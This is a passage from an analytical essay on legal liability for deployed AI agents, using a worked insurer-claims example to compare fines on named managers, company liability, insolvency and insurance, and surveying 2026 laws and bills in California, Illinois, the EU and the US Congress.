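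Suppose that, in the model, $450,000 of the $600,000 sanction is a fine and the rest is the cost of a ban. If the company pays the fine, the manager's threshold rises from 2.1% to 3.3%, which matches society's threshold only because of the figures chosen. If the whole sanction were a fine and the company paid it all, the threshold would return to 4.2%, its level without the law. An insurer that badly wants the agent approved could therefore offer a generous indemnity to cancel the law's effect.

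In Britain, FCA rules forbid regulated firms from paying an employee's regulatory fine and forbid insurers from covering it, though either can usually still pay for the employee's lawyers. Suspensions and bans are harder for a firm to offset than fines because nobody can serve them on another person's behalf. A company could compensate a manager for the risk of a ban with higher pay, but it would have to do so before anyone knew whether the AI agent would fail.

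### Scapegoats, paperwork and vacant posts

Naming a person may only produce a more official scapegoat. A company could give the post to someone who cannot question the vendor or stop the launch, in which case the regulation would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Abarca's case makes this worry reasonable. The regulators announced no fine for any other TSB executive, although moving millions of customers to a new system was not one person's project.

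Both legal models contain a partial defence against this. British regulators approve the person in advance and judge his or her conduct against what the post allowed, while an American officer can argue that he or she was powerless. These protections work only if the court or regulator looks at the person's real authority instead of the organisation chart. The insurer could make that easier by giving the operations chief a written right to suspend the agent without the chief executive's consent. If the chief executive refused to grant that right, the refusal would be useful evidence of who had been in charge.

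Day to day, paperwork is a more likely problem than injustice. A manager who fears the "reasonable steps" test will want proof that they took such steps. The $100,000 consultant's report that finds nothing new could serve as that proof, and a busy regulator might accept it. In 2025 the British government proposed to halve the regime's administrative burden, which suggests it thought much of the paperwork was not worth its cost.

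Records are still useful when they require people to explain a decision before launch, when having to do so seems to make them most self-critical. The Senior Managers Regime names people in advance, but regulators mostly question their judgement after something has gone wrong. Before an agent starts refusing claims alone, a regulator could ask for a short file containing the pilot's error rate, the plan for testing updates and the name of the person who can switch the agent off. It could then check a sample of those files against what the agents did. A consultant's report would be little help to a manager whose agent had a 9% error rate and no plan for testing updates.

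Good candidates may also decline the named post. Even a careful manager who approved one agent a year with a 2% chance of failure would face an expected loss of $9,600 from the $600,000 sanction, nearly half the $20,000 reward for approving it. The company can raise the manager's pay to compensate, but paying the extra only when agents go live raises the threshold again. A higher fixed salary avoids that problem but makes the job more painful to lose.

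British financial firms have continued to fill their senior posts under the regime since 2016, but it is harder to know who turned the posts down. Those most willing to accept may judge risk well, but they may also be close to retirement or expect to leave before anything fails. TSB's customers lost access to their accounts in 2018, and the PRA fined Abarca five years later. A manager who heavily discounts the future would find that delay reassuring and might be the keenest applicant.

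## Can the law formalise the brake by charging the company?

Sanctions on a named manager can fail, because the company may pay the fine or give the post to someone with no power to refuse deployment. The rival view is that the law should make the company pay for the harm and let it discipline its own staff. An insurer that expected to pay for every wrongly refused claim would have good reason to test its AI agents and choose carefully who approves them. It would also know much better than a regulator which of its staff had ignored bad pilot results.

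### Rules that make a company pay

Company liability takes several forms, which differ in what an injured person has to prove. Suppose again that a vendor's update makes the claims agent misread the dates on photographs and refuse several hundred valid claims.

| Rule | When the company pays | After the faulty update |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | It failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | The insurer pays if it should have tested the update |
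| Product liability | It made or sold a defective product that caused the harm | The vendor pays if the law counts its software as a product and covers this kind of loss |
| Strict liability | It caused the harm, however careful it was | The company that the law names pays, even after thorough tests |
| Vicarious liability | Its employee did wrong in the course of the job | The insurer pays if the manager or a handler was careless |

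The policyholders can also claim under their contracts, whatever caused the refusal, but many never will. Their unclaimed losses are the main source of the $40 million of third-party harm in the worked model.

Vicarious liability is a poor fit for an AI agent that acts alone. Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, explains that it generally requires a wrong by a human being or a legal entity, and an AI system is neither. As people become less involved in each decision, a claimant will find it harder to identify an employee who did something wrong.

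Under negligence law, courts may not examine the approver's decision at all. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have done. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to treat AI just as narrowly, asking only whether a company followed well-established safety practices. A court might therefore ask whether the insurer had tested the update, but not whether it should have made the handler's sign-off optional. If the insurer followed every established practice and the agent still had a 6% chance of failure, negligence law would leave the company's failure threshold at 10%, while strict liability would lower it.

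### From the company's threshold to the manager's

If the insurer must pay for all third-party harm, a failure costs it $60 million instead of $20 million. Its threshold falls from 10% to 3.3%, the same as society's.

But charging the company does not change the manager's own gains and losses. An agent with a 3.8% chance of failure would now lose the company $280,000 on average, but the manager would still expect to gain $1,760 by approving it. The company has to change the manager's incentives itself, and it can do so in several ways.

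| What the insurer changes | Before | After | Manager's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's share of the gain (b) | 1% | 0.8% | Falls from 4.2% to 3.3% |
| Chance of dismissal after a failure (q) | 0.8 | 1 | Falls from 4.2% to 3.3% |
| Cost of dismissal to the manager (D), through higher pay | $600,000 | $750,000 | Falls from 4.2% to 3.3% |
| Chance of dismissal for refusing (r) | 5% | 0 | Falls from 10.4% to 4.2% |

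The last change is the largest, and a liable company has the most obvious reason to make it. When a manager refuses the agent with a 6% chance of failure, the refusal costs the insurer $0.8 million on average without liability but saves it $1.6 million with full liability, so punishing the manager would then work against the insurer's financial interest. Other departments may take a while to notice this, and a manager who still has to meet last year's target for AI use will feel much the same pressure as before.

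Full liability also only partly solves the problem of two rivals competing for the same business. In the earlier example, a company that deployed alone took $3 million from the other, which raised each company's threshold from 10% to 25%. With full liability, the threshold is 5/60, or 8.3%. Both companies would hold back a system with a 12% chance of failure. But they would both deploy one with a 6% chance and lose $1.6 million each, because a company that held back alone would lose $3 million.

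### When dismissal is not enough

Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Employees Be Subject to Fines and Imprisonment*, asked whether the law should punish employees when their company already pays for all the harm. They concluded that it need not if the company can impose a penalty on the employee as large as the harm. Usually the company can't, because a dismissed employee can find another job and a lawsuit can recover only what the employee owns. The captain of a supertanker, for example, can cause an oil spill costing hundreds of millions of dollars, far more than the company could recover from the captain.

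In their numerical example, an employee can cut the chance of a $500,000 accident from 4% to 1% by taking care, which costs the employee $2,000 in effort. Care prevents $15,000 of harm on average, so it is worthwhile. But after an accident, the company can at most withhold the employee's pay of about $32,000. Taking care makes that loss three percentage points less likely, which is worth only about $970 to the employee. The employee therefore takes no care, even though the company pays for every accident.

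Suppose the state adds a $100,000 fine. Polinsky and Shavell assume the state can collect more than the company can, because people who don't pay criminal fines may go to jail. The employee now has about $133,000 to lose, so taking care is worth $4,000, twice what it costs.

The company benefits too. It has to offer higher wages to compensate employees for the risk of a fine, but its total cost per unit of output falls from $50,000 to $38,000 because there are fewer accidents. Polinsky and Shavell would also deduct the fine from the company's damages. Otherwise the company would pay for part of the harm twice, once to the victims and again through wages.

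They recommend strict liability for the company and a negligence standard for the employee. Employees have a strong incentive to take the required care because they pay nothing if they do, while the company's prices still reflect any harm that occurs despite that care. Britain's "reasonable steps" test for senior managers resembles the negligence standard for employees. Mistakes by courts would weaken the arrangement, because careful employees who feared being wrongly found negligent would take too much care or avoid useful work.

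The claims manager is easier to restrain than the employee in this example because the manager bears only 1% of the cost of turning an agent down, while that employee bore the whole cost of taking care. A small cut in the manager's bonus was therefore enough to lower the threshold to 3.3%.

For a $600 million failure, the insurer would have to cut the manager's share to 0.08% to reach society's threshold of 0.33%. The manager would then earn $1,600 for approving a good agent and might reject the agent to avoid the paperwork. A company facing losses that large would do better to have its board make the decision.

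Higher pay also gives employees more to lose if they are dismissed. Shavell, in *The Optimal Level of Corporate Liability* (1997), gives the example of a nuclear plant operator who could earn $50,000 elsewhere. The company might pay $70,000 so that the operator has more to lose from an error. A salary of $120,000 might be better for society, because the extra pay only moves money from the company to the operator, while the extra care protects everyone nearby. But the company bears the cost of the extra pay, so it may offer much less. High pay has another drawback if the claims manager can also be dismissed for refusing, because it makes both mistakes more frightening.

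### Companies that cannot pay

A company held liable for harm can lose no more than its assets. Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in a 1986 article, because a court's judgment has little force against someone who cannot pay it.

Suppose a failure that cost the insurer $30 million would bankrupt it. Its own losses would use up $20 million of that, leaving $10 million for policyholders. Its threshold would be 2/30, or 6.7%, however much the court awarded. It would want to deploy the 6% agent because it would expect to make $0.2 million, but society would lose an expected $1.6 million.

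The gap is much wider for a catastrophe. If the agent could cause a total loss of $600 million, society's threshold would be 0.33%, but the insurer's would still be 6.7%. At a 3% chance of failure, the company's expected gain would be $1.1 million and society's expected loss would be $16 million. The company's losses are capped, like the manager's, but at a higher amount.

Companies can also limit how much they stand to lose. Commenters on the forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* worried that developers would put dangerous models into shell companies. One suggested making insurance compulsory, as it is for cars.

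Compulsory insurance could work if the premium depended on the risk. Suppose the company had to insure the $30 million it could not pay itself. Each percentage point of risk would then add $300,000 to the premium, on top of the $300,000 that the company already expected to lose. Its threshold would return to 3.3%. A flat premium would not have this effect, because the company would pay the same for a safe agent as for a dangerous one. For the largest harms, there may be no good estimate of the risk and no insurer able to cover it.

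### The law at the end of 2026

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system can no longer argue that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm. According to Baker Botts' *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense*, they can still dispute causation and foreseeability or argue that someone else was partly at fault, so the law does not create strict liability.

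AB 316 probably changes the insurer's threshold very little. Baker Botts thinks courts were likely to reject the defence anyway, as a Canadian tribunal did in 2024 when Air Canada tried to disown wrong advice from its chatbot. The law may have more effect on the records companies keep. The firm advises clients to keep test results, monitoring logs and a history of model updates as evidence of reasonable care, and a claims manager could use the same records to justify a refusal.

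Courts elsewhere have also held companies responsible for what their AI produces. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court found Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users could check them. Petrin finds that courts generally look at how a company designed, controlled and supervised its system. In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court indicated that a vendor could be liable because employers had delegated hiring decisions to its tool, though the case depended on anti-discrimination law. But courts do not hold companies liable for every error, and OpenAI won a defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT.

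The European Union goes further for physical harm. Its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show that the product was defective but not that the company was careless, and a court can presume the defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would be little help to a policyholder whose claim the agent had wrongly refused.

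A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped more. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had led to the harmful output. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) talks with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left, as part of renewed calls for legislation.

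In the United States, the campaign group Future of Life Institute published two model bills in July 2026, which are templates for legislators and have no legal force unless enacted. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes strict liability for developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones. It would apply if a model caused at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. The bill would exempt companies that deploy the models, so it would not change the insurer's threshold.

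The other bill, *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), would make frontier models products under existing state law. The institute's summary is unclear about whether deployers would be liable. It describes liability as falling only on frontier developers, but also provides for developers, distributors and deployers to share it. Both bills would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which could exclude a dangerous model trained more efficiently.

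Illinois considered moving in the opposite direction. Senate Bill 3444 would have shielded frontier developers from liability for catastrophes, including those involving biological or nuclear weapons, unless they caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In return, they would have had to publish safety protocols and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill and said its approach would reduce serious risks while still getting the technology to people and businesses. Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law typically ignores a company's state of mind when its activity is highly dangerous.

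In the worked model, such a shield would return a company's threshold to 10% precisely where society's was lowest. But the bill stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's official record, *SB3444* (2026), shows that it went back to the Senate's Assignments Committee on 22 May without a full Senate vote.

Illinois instead enacted Senate Bill 315, which requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The governor signed it on 6 July (ABC7 Chicago, 2026, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*). The law imposes a formal control but does not charge developers for harm.

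Liability has also gained support in Washington. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has embraced liability as a way to enforce AI safety. A bipartisan group of senators wants civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. A House Democrat has drafted a bill to make developers easier to sue, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

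Existing law may be inadequate, however. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt the law covers agents that go rogue. In early December, Rossini (2026) still saw essential gaps in the law, especially for model developers, in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*

### What weakens the price of a failure

A company discounts any harm it does not expect to pay for. Patients have already sued American health insurers, alleging that AI systems improperly denied them care, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. Such plaintiffs may struggle to show what happened inside the model, but they may not always have to. Lior told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault without examining the car's data.

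Most of the insurer's customers either do not know the refusal was wrong or think it too small to fight. If only a quarter of the $40 million reached them, a failure would cost the insurer $30 million, and its threshold would be 6.7% even if it could afford much more. Polinsky and Shavell's remedy is to set damages by dividing the harm by the chance of having to pay. Each successful claimant would then receive four times the loss, and the insurer would again pay $40 million in total.

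Some forms of liability also discourage a company from looking for faults. Under a negligence rule, a bad pilot result can become evidence that the company knew of the danger. A commenter on the forum post argued that no-fault liability avoids this, since a company that has to pay whether or not it knew may as well learn about its risks. But Hamdani and Klement show that very harsh penalties on a firm, of the kind that destroyed the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, might discourage monitoring for misconduct. This drawback is serious in the case of the claims agent, because if the insurer stopped re-examining a sample of refusals, the manager would lose the main reason to worry about customers who never complain.

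Contracts can move the cost to a company that can't prevent the harm. Software makers usually sell their products "as is" and disclaim all liability, and the Future of Life Institute complains that frontier developers push responsibility onto smaller firms that can do little to test or fix the model. If the vendor could reduce the chance of failure by one percentage point with a $300,000 test, that would be worth $600,000 to an insurer facing full liability, so the insurer should be willing to pay for it. A large insurer might negotiate this, but a small one would probably have to accept the vendor's standard terms. Both model bills would void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability to its customers.

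The reverse arrangement also has a drawback. If the vendor promised to reimburse the insurer for the full $40 million, the insurer's threshold would go back to 10%. The vendor would then have the reason to be careful, provided it could pay, but the claims manager would still decide which claims the agent handled alone.

Liability insurers are becoming warier of AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. That month Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) advised underwriters to consider AI-specific terms because new state laws might let more people sue.

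An exclusion can make a company more careful. If the home insurer had bought outside cover for the $40 million at a flat premium, its threshold would be 10%. An exclusion would lower that to 3.3% if the company could pay everything itself, or to 6.7% if it could pay only $30 million. But in the second case, policyholders would go without most of their money. Cover priced on the agent's record would serve them better than either.

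### Would liability slow useful AI?

The main objection is that companies would deploy fewer useful systems. Dean Ball, in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025), points out that American law has limited liability for many innovations, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. Software makers have also mostly avoided liability, and Ball fears that exposing them to it could halt an industry that has driven American growth for two decades.

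Weil replies that a technology as valuable as AI will still attract investment after developers pay for its risks, and that society should want only innovation that does more good than harm. He compares charging developers to making power stations pay for their pollution. He is right in the baseline model, because the only agents that full liability stops the insurer from deploying are those that would do society more harm than good.

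But that result depends on the company receiving all the benefits. If policyholders also gain $3 million from quick payment, society's threshold is 8.3%, but an insurer facing full liability counts only its own $2 million gain. Its threshold is 3.3%, so it refuses the 6% agent even though society would be better off with it. If customers would pay higher premiums for faster claims, the company could collect some of that $3 million and its threshold would rise. Otherwise the objection has force, especially for systems whose benefits go mostly to people who don't pay for them.

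Ball himself proposes that AI systems could negotiate contracts setting out who bears which risk, in exchange for a shield against lawsuits. A florist might get generous cover from an AI company and a hospital much less. This suits companies that can bargain with each other, such as the insurer and its vendor. A reader replied that the harder question concerns injured outsiders who have no contract with the developer. Ball would include terms to compensate them, but accepts that the scheme would not cover catastrophes. He also doubts that liability alone does much about extreme risks, because managers tend to disregard them.

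Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. That leaves negligence, which he thinks can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. So for now, American companies probably pay too little for the harm their AI causes more often than they pay too much.

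### Would the brake survive?

Petrin expects AI to speed up a shift towards holding the company accountable, with managers' personal fault playing only a marginal role. Harm from an AI system may come from many small decisions, with no single person clearly at fault. He therefore proposes that companies owe a duty to use AI safely, whether or not any individual made a mistake. Managers would be stewards who make sure suitable systems and controls are in place.

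He presents this as a long-term prospect. In the short term, company liability may increase career risk at the top, because a lawsuit against a company can still have consequences for the people who run it. Under Delaware law, directors must set up a system of controls and cannot ignore obvious warnings, though courts have found them liable only for extreme failures. Courts have recently been stricter about risks central to the business, which at an insurer could well include the handling of claims. If courts had already made other insurers pay for wrongful refusals by AI, a board would find it hard to claim that it had no warning.

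Whether the public needs the manager to fear for their career depends on how well the company's liability works. Suppose the board and the manager can each stop the 6% agent.

| Situation | Company's threshold | Manager's threshold | The 6% agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability; refusing costs only the bonus | 10% | 4.2% | The manager blocks it |
| No liability; 5% chance of dismissal for refusing | 10% | 10.4% | It goes ahead |
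| Full liability; 5% chance of dismissal for refusing | 3.3% | 10.4% | The board blocks it |
| Company can pay only $30 million; refusing costs only the bonus | 6.7% | 4.2% | The manager blocks it |
| Company can pay only $30 million; manager rarely blamed (q = 0.1) | 6.7% | 33% | It goes ahead |

When a manager could be dismissed for refusing to deploy an agent, company liability can still make the company cautious, as the third row shows. But that row assumes that the company would lose no business by holding back. If a rival would take $3 million from it, the company's threshold rises to 8.3%, and it would deploy the agent with a 6% chance of failure after all. A manager's fear of being blamed for a failure would still be useful then, as it would when the company cannot pay for the harm or does not expect to. If the law removed personal blame before dealing with insolvency and unpaid claims,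 it would remove the brake without putting much in its place. The third row also assumes that the board knows the agent's chance of failure, but the board may have only the manager's estimate to rely on.

Petrin's idea of stewardship could preserve some career risk by attaching it to different conduct. The insurer could dismiss a manager for launching an agent without a plan for testing updates, even if nothing had gone wrong. Suppose an annual audit gave such a manager a one in two chance of losing the job, an expected loss of $300,000. The manager's expected loss from an agent with a 3% chance of failure is only $14,400, and that loss might not come for years. A penalty for missing tests would therefore take effect sooner, and it would apply equally whether the agent risked a rare catastrophe or slow harm. The auditors would have to re-run some of the tests themselves, or the audit would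 only check paperwork.
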